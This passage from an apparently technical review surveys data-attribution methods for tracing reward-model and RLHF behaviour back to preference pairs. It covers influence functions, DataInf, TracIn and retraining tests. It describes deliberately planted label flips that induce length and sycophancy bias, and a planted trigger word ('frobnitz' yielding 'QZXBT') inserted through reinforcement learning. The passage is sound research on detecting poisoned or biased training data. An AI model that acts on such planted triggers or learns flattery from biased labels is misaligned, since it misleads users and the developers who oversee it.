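A positive score means that more weight on pair $i$ raises the target loss, so the pair makes the model worse at what the target set represents, while a negative score means the pair helps. Since each pair starts with weight $1/n$, removing it corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in the target loss is $-\mathcal{I}_i/n$. Some other methods use the opposite sign, so anyone deleting the highest-scoring pairs should first check the convention.

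For a preference pair, write $m_i = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the margin by which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The gradient of the preference loss is then

$$\nabla\ell_i = -\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\big[\nabla r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ in front of the bracket is the probability the model gives to the wrong order, so a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect. Replacing $r_\theta$ with the DPO score $s_\theta$ gives the formula for DPO.

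Swapping a pair's label changes the gradient by the whole bracket, whatever the margin, because $\sigma(m_i)$ and $\sigma(-m_i)$ add up to 1. Deleting a pair that the model has learned thoroughly changes very little, but swapping its label could change a lot, so a researcher who plans to relabel pairs needs a score that estimates the effect of relabelling rather than deletion.

The choice of target set matters just as much, since the score measures only the effect on that set's loss. To look for a bias towards long responses in Anthropic-HH, Min and colleagues took 6,121 held-out pairs and kept the 2,629 in which annotators had chosen the shorter response. A training pair with a positive score makes the reward model worse at ranking those pairs. But annotators may often have chosen the shorter response because the longer one contained a mistake, in which case a positive score could also mean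 that a training pair makes the model less sensitive to mistakes.

### A reward model with one parameter

To illustrate the calculation and its main weakness, suppose a reward model scores each response as $w$ times its length in hundreds of words. Three training pairs have length differences (chosen minus rejected) of +1, +1 and −1, so annotators preferred the longer response twice and the shorter one once.

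The best fit gives the longer response a probability of two-thirds, so $\sigma(w) = 2/3$ and $w = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The curvature of each pair's loss is $\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w)) = 2/9$, so the mean curvature $H$ is also $2/9$. The gradient is $-1/3$ for each +1 pair and $+2/3$ for the −1 pair.

The target set is one further pair in which an annotator preferred the response that was 100 words shorter. The model gets this wrong, with a loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and a gradient of $2/3$. The influence scores are

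$$\mathcal{I}_{+1} = -\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{2}\cdot\big(-\tfrac{1}{3}\big) = +1.0, \qquad \mathcal{I}_{-1} = -\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = -2.0$$

The influence estimates have the right signs. Pairs that favour length make the model worse on a target that favours brevity, and the pair that favours brevity makes it better. The dataset is small enough that we can also refit the model and compare the results with these estimates.

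| Change to the training data | Predicted change in target loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one +1 pair | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Swap the label of one +1 pair | −1.00 | −0.69 |
| Remove the −1 pair | +0.67 | Grows without bound |

Removing one +1 pair leaves one +1 pair and one −1 pair, so $w$ drops to zero and the target loss drops to 0.69. The prediction is fairly close. Removing the −1 pair leaves only pairs that favour length. The training loss then keeps falling as $w$ rises, so no finite $w$ minimises it, and the refitted weight and the target loss both grow without limit.

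The prediction failed because it assumed that the curvature would stay the same, even though the −1 pair was the only thing keeping $w$ from growing without limit. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps and often penalises large changes, so $w$ would stay finite, but the estimate could still be far too small. This matters because a rare pair that alone teaches or restrains a behaviour is what an investigator would most like to find.

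### DataInf and gradient compression

With one parameter, the Hessian is a single number. Min and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This still left about 42 million trainable parameters. The full Hessian would have a row and a column for each trainable parameter and take up about 7 petabytes.

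DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues introduced, avoids building this matrix. It approximates the Hessian from the gradients of the individual training pairs, written $g_j$, and adds a small constant $\lambda$ to stop the parameters from moving too far in flat directions. Then it takes a shortcut. Instead of inverting the average of the pairs' contributions, it averages their inverses:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\lambda I + g_j g_j^{\top}\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{g_j g_j^{\top}}{\lambda + g_j^{\top}g_j}\right)$$

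Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term on the right involves only one gradient, so the influence score reduces to dot products between gradients, which are fast to compute.

In the one-parameter example with $\lambda = 0.02$, this shortcut gives an inverse curvature of about 5.8 instead of 4.5. The scores become 1.3 and −2.6, too large by the same factor, so their order is unchanged. With millions of parameters, the approximation distorts some directions more than others, so the order can change. The theoretical limit on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Min and colleagues did not measure the actual error, because calculating exact influence is infeasible for a model of this size. Instead, they tested whether they could use the scores to find biased labels they had planted.

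DataInf also needs a lot of storage. One gradient takes up 160 MB, so 100,000 pairs would need almost 16 terabytes. Without that much space, DataInf has to recompute the gradients, which takes at least two passes of backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) over the data. Min and colleagues instead compress each gradient. They shuffle its entries, randomly multiply each by +1 or −1, divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the entries in each bin. Unrelated entries in the same bin tend to cancel out, so the dot product of two compressed gradients stays close to that of the originals.

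A compressed gradient takes 256 KB, and 100,000 of them fit into about 24 GB. For that many pairs and a target set of 1,000, DataInf took 28.8 hours. The new method took 11.1 hours to compress the gradients and another 92 seconds to compute the scores, which makes it about 2.5 times faster. In the sycophancy experiment, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with DataInf's. This shows that compression loses little, but it doesn't measure DataInf's own error.

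The larger saving comes from reusing the compressed training gradients to study other behaviours. They are already on disk, so a new target set needs only its own gradients and another round of dot products. A developer could check the same dataset for verbosity, flattery and refusals with little more computation than checking for one of them.

### TracIn, TRAK and LESS

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs many attribution methods from shared components. The methods can share components because they mostly compare the gradients of training examples with the gradient of a target. They differ mainly in how they treat the curvature and in which version of the model they take the gradients from.

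TracIn drops the Hessian altogether. It takes the dot product of the training gradient and the target gradient at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each by the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and adds them up:

$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

$\theta_t$ is the model at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate there. A positive score means the example lowered the target loss. TracIn doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it can credit an example that mattered early in training but later became redundant. However, it doesn't account for how later training steps may have reinforced or undone the example's effect.

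TRAK keeps a form of curvature but approximates the network with a linear model. The linear model's inputs are the network's gradients, randomly projected onto much shorter vectors so that the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly. Researchers often average the scores over several trained checkpoints, which reduces noise but multiplies the computation.

LESS modifies TracIn in two ways. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. LESS therefore replaces the training example's raw gradient with the update Adam would make for that example. It also replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which depends only on the two vectors' directions.

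Because cosine similarity ignores gradient length, it can misjudge the relative influence of preference pairs. In the one-parameter example, a gradient can only point up or down, so all three training pairs get a cosine similarity of +1 or −1. The −1 pair has twice the influence of each +1 pair, but its cosine score is no larger in magnitude. For raw gradients, taking the cosine cancels the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ completely, which removes the information about how well the model already ranks the pair. Adam's rescaling makes the cancellation less exact.

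### Following preference data through SFT, PPO and DPO

*More RLHF, More Trust?*, first posted in 2024, was an early attempt to apply influence scores to each stage of preference training. Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B on Anthropic-HH. They wanted to explain why the models became better at recognising immoral actions but also more biased and less truthful. The models also leaked 12% more private information on average. Most of this increase appeared after the supervised stage, unlike the increase in bias.

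Li and colleagues used DataInf with a different loss for each stage. For SFT, they used the ordinary language-modelling loss on the chosen response. For DPO, they used the DPO loss, so the DPO scores measure influence on the language model itself. They also studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. Influence functions couldn't trace a preference pair's effect through this stage, so they calculated its influence on the reward model instead. The PPO scores therefore leave out the last step, in which the reward shapes the language model's behaviour.

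Their target sets consisted of the model's own responses to benchmark questions, from before and after the stage in question. A positive contribution is supposed to mean that a training pair pushed the model in the direction it changed. That holds only if the later response counts as the chosen one, but the paper's description, read in order, makes it the rejected one.

DataInf suits models trained with LoRA, but these models were fully fine-tuned, so Li and colleagues approximated the change in each layer's weights with small matrices before calculating the scores. They argue that the approach is theoretically sound because the losses are convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. However, the derivation requires the losses to be convex in the neural network's parameters, and they are convex only in the model's outputs.

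To get one number for each stage and each aspect of trustworthiness, they averaged the scores over the dataset after dividing by the largest:

$$C = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathcal{I}_i}{\max_j|\mathcal{I}_j|}$$

The minus sign makes helpful pairs count as positive, and $C$ lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the largest score lets a single extreme pair shrink $C$, so a small value can mean either that the data had little effect or that a handful of pairs had a large one. For truthfulness in the SFT stage of Pythia-6.9B, $C$ was only 0.021, which Li and colleagues attribute to a few examples having most of the influence.

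Li and colleagues reported that higher totals corresponded to the observed changes on the benchmarks, and treated this as a check on the method. The check is weak because the target sets were built from the changes that this training had produced, so one would expect the training data to push the models toward those changes. They also picked training examples that looked harmful and found that the scores mostly matched intuition. They suggested that developers could use the scores to prune a dataset, but did not retrain a model without the high-scoring pairs. The benchmark results are good evidence that training on Anthropic-HH changed the models, but the scores add little evidence about which pairs were responsible.

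### From pair scores to a source total

A more basic problem with adding up influence scores over an entire training set is that the exact total is zero. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the pairs sum to zero, so their influence scores do too. In the one-parameter example, the scores are +1, +1 and −2. DataInf's scores also sum to zero, because each is proportional to the pair's gradient.

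A total like the one Li and colleagues calculated can therefore differ from zero only because training stopped away from the minimum or because of approximations. If the model had not finished learning from the data, the total roughly indicates what a little more of the same training would do, not how much the dataset contributed compared with never using it.

For one source among several, the total is usually not zero. It is the rate at which the target loss would change if every pair from the source gained the same small amount of weight. This is useful to a developer who wants to adjust the proportions of a mixture slightly. Removing the source is a much larger change, and the total can be a very inaccurate estimate of its effect.

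Suppose both +1 pairs in the example came from the same source. Their scores add up to 2.0, which predicts that removing the source would lower the target loss by 0.67. Removing each pair separately and adding the two reductions gives 0.81. The true reduction is 1.10, because when both pairs are gone, only the pair favouring brevity is left, $w$ falls without limit, and the target loss approaches zero. Removing one +1 pair shows only part of its effect while the other remains, as happened with the overlapping datasets A and B when a developer removed one at a time.

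If training uses plain gradient descent with small steps and frequent checkpoints, TracIn's scores over all examples sum to roughly the fall in the target loss during training. A source's total can then be treated as its share of that fall. But this division ignores redundancy between sources, as do the single-run Shapley values that take the least compute.

A source's total influence also depends on its size. A large source can have a large total even if each of its pairs has almost no effect, while a small source of very influential pairs may have a lower total. The total is more useful to a developer deciding whether to drop a source, while the average per pair is fairer for comparing the quality of two annotator pools. If half of a source's pairs encourage a behaviour and half discourage it, their influences can cancel out in both measures. Adding up absolute values would show that the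 source matters, but not in which direction.

*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) tested a source-level score on four tabular datasets covering loans, criminal reoffending and bank marketing. The score takes the training rows with the highest influence on a prediction, adds up their absolute influence scores by source and corrects for each source's share of the data. It then multiplies the result by the size of the prediction's gradient in that source's columns. The baseline uses the gradient size alone.

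| Dataset | How often the source-level score ranked the right source first | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| Home Credit (loans) | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| Bank Marketing | 48.1% | 50.3% |

The score beat the baseline on three datasets, but the gain was large only on COMPAS. It did slightly worse on Bank Marketing, though the difference was not significant after correcting for the four tests. Nautival points out that the first three datasets combine information from separate upstream sources, while Bank Marketing is a single survey table that was split up afterwards.

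These results are only somewhat encouraging for preference data. The method requires knowing which columns belong to which source, and preference data has no equivalent. Pairs from all annotator pools and teacher models train the same parameters, and their prompts often overlap. If a source-level score has trouble with one table cut into parts, it may well have trouble with two annotator pools that labelled similar conversations. Identifying the right source is also easier than predicting how much a behaviour would change if that source were removed.

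### How closely the estimates match retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers can remove examples one at a time, retrain, and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. They usually measure agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the numbers. It is 1 if the method puts the examples in exactly the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one, and −1 if its order is reversed.

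Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used a strict version of this test. They removed an example from one training update and replayed the rest of the run with the same data in the same order. Any difference in the final model, apart from tiny numerical errors, was due to that example. They compared these differences with estimates that follow an example's effect through the rest of training:

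$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_s H_s\big)\right]\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ is the step at which the model sees example $i$, $T$ is the end of training, and $H_s$ is the Hessian for the batch of examples at step $s$. Each factor in the product describes how one later step alters the effect. This formula assumes plain gradient descent, so Deng and colleagues also derived a version for AdamW.

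For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the AdamW version reached correlations of 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the learning rate, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for the plain version on the same runs. For Llama 3.2-1B, the AdamW version ranged from 0.28 at the highest learning rate to 0.67 at the lowest, and the plain version from 0.16 to 0.33. Using a formula for the wrong optimiser roughly halved the correlation. An image classifier showed the largest proportional improvement, a sixfold rise, but the correlation only went from 0.015 to 0.09, which is still nearly useless.

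After this correction, most of the remaining error came from treating each step's response as linear. These errors grow with the learning rate and accumulate over the remaining steps, so estimates were most accurate for examples near the end of training and for runs with low learning rates. Comparing two sources is therefore risky if a developer trained on one much earlier than the other. Low learning rates also normally change a model less, so the estimates may work best when there is little change in behaviour to explain.

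Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They trained each model on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the training 50 times, each time without one of the passages. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on 64 other passages.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
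|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, an influence function with layer-by-layer curvature | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| AdamW version of the trajectory estimate, on a sample of parameters | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AdamW version, on all parameters | 0.85 | Too large to run | Too large to run |

A method with a correlation of 0.40 does better than chance but still makes many mistakes. If both sets of numbers were roughly bell-shaped, it would put two randomly chosen passages in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with about 73% for a correlation of 0.63. That may be enough to decide which pairs to inspect first, or to improve a selection of thousands of pairs on average, but it is not enough to attribute a behaviour to an individual pair.

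The better method, the AdamW estimate, also needs the optimiser's internal state at each step. The developer must record this during training, so an outside auditor rarely has it. Someone who has only the finished model and its data has to use methods like EK-FAC, which did much worse here on the two larger models. Full EK-FAC was also slower on OLMo 3, taking about 57 minutes for the 64 passages, compared with about 3 minutes for the AdamW estimate.

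None of these tests used preference pairs, and the comparisons did not include DataInf. The training runs by Liu and colleagues lasted just 16 updates, while Li and colleagues trained with DPO for three passes over their data. Because errors accumulate, the estimates may be less accurate for longer runs. Deng and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning.

Replaying a run also shows only what an example did to one model, not its average effect over many runs. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) comes closer to that average. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, predict each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, and calculate the correlation between predictions and results. Nautival obtained an LDS of 0.64 for a small transformer trained from scratch, with both Traceprop and the best version of an existing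 tool. This suggests that summed scores can predict the effect of changing many examples at once. But a random subset contains some of every source, so similar examples usually remain to make up for the missing ones, whereas removing a whole source removes those similar examples too.

The same test failed on a pretrained language model. When Nautival fine-tuned Pythia-160M to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no method scored above about 0.07. The estimated ceiling, the best score any method could achieve given the randomness of retraining, was only 0.17, with an uncertainty of 0.32. Nautival's explanation is that a pretrained model relies on what it learned in pretraining and barely depends on any one fine-tuning example. If so, the effect of a single pair may often be too small to measure even by retraining, but the effect of an entire source could still be detectable.

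## Tests in which the cause is planted

An attribution method always ranks some preference pairs highest, but usually nobody knows whether those pairs caused the behaviour. If researchers plant the cause themselves, they can check the ranking against their list of alterations.

Planted causes are less realistic than natural ones. A planted fault has a single mechanism and sits in a limited number of items, while the sycophancy that OLMo 3 picked up from its preference data seems to come from the whole set. Planted items also tend to share an obvious mark, such as a made-up word, that a simple search would find. Researchers who know what they planted can choose a target set to match, which is much harder for someone investigating an unexplained behaviour. So if a method fails on a planted cause, there is little reason to trust it on a natural one, but a pass is only moderately encouraging.

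### Flipped labels in a reward model

Min and colleagues planted two biases in Anthropic-HH, each in its own set of 15,000 pairs. For length bias, they took a fifth of the pairs and swapped the label wherever annotators had chosen the shorter response. This changed 984 labels (6.56%). For sycophancy bias, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated every response's sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers swapped the label wherever the rejected response was more sycophantic than the chosen one, but by less than 1.5 points. This changed about 626 labels (4.17%). The cut-off leaves out the most blatant cases, so the planted sycophancy is fairly mild. The ratings are also rough. On a sample of 100, their correlation with two researchers' ratings was 0.56, and the correlation between the two researchers' ratings was only 0.62.

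The team then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each altered set and scored the training pairs by their influence on an unbiased target set. For length, the target set was the held-out pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. For sycophancy, it was 171 held-out pairs in which the less sycophantic response was preferred.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

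| Score used to rank the pairs | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the target set | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's lack of confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the target set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest target examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance scores compare the model's internal activations on a training pair with its activations on the target set. Min and colleagues gave these scores an unfair advantage by using the answer key to pick the layer at which they worked best, but the scores still did far worse than influence.

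For length, comparing word counts would be a stronger baseline. The chosen response is longer in every planted pair and, judging by the proportions in the data, in between 60% and 72% of the others. Flagging every pair with a longer chosen response would therefore get an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.70 without computing any gradients. Influence still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

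An AUC of 0.8 also leaves many false alarms when the planted pairs are rare. To catch 80% of the flipped length labels, the influence detector has to flag about a third of the unflipped pairs too, so only 787 of the roughly 5,500 flagged pairs, or one in seven, are planted. For sycophancy, it has to flag about half of the unflipped pairs, and only about one in 16 flagged pairs is planted. Anthropic-HH presumably contained biased labels before any were flipped, so some of these false alarms may be correct detections that are scored as mistakes.

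Min and colleagues also tested language models as detectors. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three worked examples and asked which response in each pair was more helpful and honest. At the same false-alarm rate, influence detected 5.3% more of the flipped length labels than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the margins were 14.8% and 11.9%. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help. GPT-4o came close on length even though both models date from 2024 and the prompt didn't ask them to look for a particular bias, whereas the target set was designed to expose one.

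### Relabelling the suspects

Finding the flipped labels is useful if correcting them repairs the reward model. To test whether it does, Min and colleagues swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the model. They evaluated the sycophancy model on the 171 target pairs and on 150 others in which the more sycophantic response had been preferred. The last column combines the results from both sets.

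| Training labels | Correct, less sycophantic response won | Correct, more sycophantic response won | Correct, all 321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Top 2.09% swapped | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Top 4.17% swapped | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Top 6.26% swapped | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Original labels, no planting | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

Swapping about 314 labels nearly restores the results of the original data, even though many of those labels were probably not planted. Swapping more raises accuracy on the target pairs well above the original level. Min and colleagues think this gain may come from correcting biases already in the dataset. That may be part of the explanation, but some improvement was almost guaranteed because the same 171 pairs were used to choose which labels to swap and to measure the resulting accuracy. On the 150 pairs not used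 to choose labels, accuracy fell by 6 points. Overall, the most heavily relabelled model got 225 pairs right, compared with 218 for the model trained on the original labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the length results, relabelling raised accuracy on pairs where the shorter response won from 49.9% to as much as 64.1%, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs where the longer response won. The two groups make up the whole held-out set, on which the model trained on the original labels gets about 49% right, no better than guessing. Relabelling therefore moved this reward model's preference towards shorter responses without making it noticeably better at recognising good ones.

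### What the target set decides

Changing the target set can nearly reverse the ranking of pairs. When Min and colleagues replaced the held-out pairs where the shorter response won with those where the longer one won, the AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.202, much worse than guessing. The planted pairs now appeared to be among the most helpful in the dataset. Using all the held-out pairs together gave a usable but weaker ranking.

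This is a serious risk for natural faults. If a held-out sample contains the annotators' own bias and a developer assumes it represents good judgement, the developer could keep the biased pairs and delete the others.

Target examples from a different dataset also work less well. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was the more helpful one, the AUC for length dropped to 0.620. The small number of pairs does not explain the drop, because detection with pairs from Anthropic-HH stopped improving at about 50. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a newer model wrote the responses. Developers who commission expert examples of good behaviour will often have the same problem, since the experts will rarely work with the same prompts and responses as the original annotators.

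### Labels that nobody altered

Min and colleagues also ran their detector on the original Anthropic-HH labels. Four annotators, two of them authors, compared the responses in the 100 highest-scoring pairs and in 100 random pairs without seeing the recorded labels. A pair counted as mislabelled if they preferred the response labelled as rejected.

| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
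| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the most useful result in the study for someone curating data, because no one planted the bad labels. Reviewing the top 100 pairs for length would find three to four times as many bad labels as reviewing a random sample. Deleting all 100 pairs without reading them would discard 38 labels that the annotators agreed with.

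The survey is weaker evidence about why the original annotators chose as they did, because the new annotators judged which response was more helpful, not whether length or flattery had swayed the original annotators. In one of the printed examples, a user is locked out of a car, and the original annotator preferred a response recommending an app for jump-starts to a shorter one suggesting roadside assistance. The annotator may have preferred it for its length, but may also have missed the mistake. A random sample of pairs with longer chosen responses would have been a better comparison group, since it would show how many of the 47 the detector found by favouring long chosen responses.

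### Correcting an annotator's priorities

If many of an annotator's labels are wrong for the same reason, correcting the reason is more efficient than correcting the labels. Min and colleagues tested this with two simulated annotators, Alice and Bob, who compare responses using HelpSteer2's human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each annotator multiplies these ratings by its own weights and prefers the response with the higher total. Alice, the expert, uses weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in that order, so she marks responses down for verbosity. One version of Bob uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so verbosity counts almost three times as much as correctness. Bob's labels agree with Alice's about 73% of the time.

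Bob labels 8,218 pairs and Alice 432. The researchers train a reward model on Bob's labels and score each of his pairs by its influence on Alice's. They split his pairs into a better and a worse half at the median score, then fit a support vector machine to the differences in ratings to find a boundary between the two halves. This boundary gives Bob a new set of weights.

The new weights raised Bob's agreement with Alice by an average of 15.8% across five versions of Bob, and 50 of her labels were enough to get most of the benefit. The two distance scores from the earlier experiment made his labels worse. Although the new weights improved Bob's labels, they raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%.

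The result shows what is wrong with a source, which a ranked list of pairs does not show directly. A developer could use it to rewrite an annotator pool's instructions. But the simulation makes this easy, because Alice and Bob agree on how correct and how wordy each response is and differ only in how much weight they give each quality. Real annotators also disagree about whether an answer is correct, and changing the weights would not resolve that. The feedback was also not given to any human annotators.

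### When the model trains on its own responses

In RLHF, the reward model and the language model's own rollouts come between a preference pair and the behaviour. To trace a behaviour back to preference pairs, an investigator would have to find the rollouts that reinforced it and then the pairs that made the reward model score those rollouts highly. So far, researchers have mostly worked on finding the rollouts.

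Tracing behaviour to individual rollouts is difficult because each rollout changes the model, which then writes different rollouts. Removing one from an early round of training could change all the later ones. Standard attribution methods assume a fixed dataset. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking at one round at a time. Within a round of PPO, the model trains on a fixed batch of recent experience, so the researchers can compare each item's gradient with the gradient of a target, such as the expected reward. On small games and control tasks, they removed the items with harmful scores, reran the round, and usually got a better result. The items with the most harmful scores were often ones where the algorithm had badly misjudged how good an action was.

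They also used the scores to train GPT-Neo-2.7B to write less toxic text. Discarding about half of the responses in each round cut the total running time to about a quarter. The scores don't show which rollouts were responsible for the final model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear counterfactual interpretation, because it leaves out each item's effect on later rounds.

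*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) filters rollouts in a similar way when training models to reason. The method computes a target gradient from human-written solutions, discards every rollout whose gradient points the other way, and gives more weight to those that agree most. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points over ordinary PPO across five models. Ordinary PPO does not use the human solutions to filter rollouts, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. As in the detoxification experiment, the correct attribution is unknown, so the method's attribution cannot be checked against it.

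### A planted trigger

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of open tools for planting a behaviour in reinforcement learning and testing whether attribution methods can find its cause. The planted behaviour is to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten examples of this behaviour, then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO. In the first 200 steps, a rollout containing QZXBT had a 50% chance of being eligible for a large extra reward. The rollouts that received this reward are the answer key for checking attribution methods.

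A retraining test supports the key, though it used a similar earlier setup in which the extra reward was available throughout training, not just at the start. The test measured the share of 20 new prompts with the trigger that produced QZXBT. Training without the rewarded rollouts lowered this rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points for three random seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference. But the rewarded rollouts were only part of the cause. With one seed, the rate was still about 65% without them, because the ten supervised examples had already taught the model much of the behaviour.

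Nautiyal first computed one gradient for each training step and gave all the rollouts in that step the same score. For an answer key of N rollouts, the table shows how many of the N top-ranked rollouts are in the key.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TRAK-style score | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
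| Gradient size alone, with no target | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Best possible with one score per step | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

All the attribution methods do more than four times as well as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, works just as well. This ranking beats every targeted method with two of the three seeds and falls slightly behind with the third.

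This happens because GRPO compares each score with the group's average, so four responses that all score 0 produce no gradient. If one gets a bonus of 8 and the others stay at 0, their differences from the average are +6 and −2. GRPO divides these by their spread to get about +1.7 and −0.6, which produce a large gradient. A method that favours large gradients will therefore find the steps with the planted reward, even if it detects nothing specific to QZXBT. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps that had produced some gradient, every method did about as well as chance.

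Gradient size doesn't explain the results of Min and colleagues in the same way. A ranking by size alone ignores the target set, so changing that set could not have moved the AUC from 0.800 to 0.202. Their scores must depend on gradient direction, even if they mostly reflect length.

### Fluent responses and lucky draws

One score for a whole step can't separate the responses within it, so Nautiyal also computed a gradient for each response. The training logs did not include the text of the original responses, so the study used new ones from the model at step 100. The task was to distinguish responses containing QZXBT from other responses to the same prompt.

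By this point, 82% to 93% of the responses contained the word. This created another false clue, because responses without it were now unusual and had a low probability under the model. With seed 2, ranking responses by their average log-probability per token, a measure of fluency under the model, gave an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 and 0.652 for the two targeted scores. On all three checkpoints, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method that Nautiyal compared it with on the same responses.

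Nautiyal then adjusted for fluency and used a more careful target, the difference between the gradients of two sentences that differed only in the trigger word. The table shows the resulting AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (similarity to the target) | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

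A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that gradient size works and direction is useless, and one who ran only seed 1 would conclude the opposite. When Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the same seed 1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from chance. The confidence intervals don't reflect this change because they only cover variation within one set of responses. Before running the test, Nautiyal had decided that direction would have to clearly beat both chance and gradient size to count as a success, and it didn't do so on any of the three seeds.

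One signal did hold up with every seed. Nautiyal took the gradient of just the QZXBT tokens and compared it with a target built from the same word where it occurred in the model's actual responses. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, all clearly above zero. With a target that put QZXBT at the start of a reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. Two gradients for the same made-up word should perhaps be similar, but the failure of the second target shows that the context matters too. In the gradient of a full response, the many ordinary tokens outweigh the few that carry the behaviour.

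Scoring individual words or passages may therefore work better, at least for behaviours that appear in particular words. Sycophancy and excessive caution are often spread over an entire answer, and Nautiyal leaves open whether the signal would persist for such behaviours.

The study has one author and covers one small model, one reinforcement learning algorithm and one made-up word. Only the cosine method had a full test on individual responses, and the problem with gradient size may be different under PPO or DPO. The study is more useful for its specific reasons why a good score can be misleading than for its overall judgement of the methods. Other researchers can check for these problems with little extra work by adding a ranking by gradient size, a ranking by fluency, and several seeds and sets of responses. A search for "QZXBT" would also have found nearly all the planted rollouts, so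 the experiment can't show what attribution would add for a behaviour without such a marker.

### Predicting side effects by reading the data

If auditors could predict a dataset's effects by reading it, they would need neither gradients nor a trained model. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether language models can make such predictions, using datasets whose effects the researchers had already measured by training models on them. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning data rather than preference pairs.

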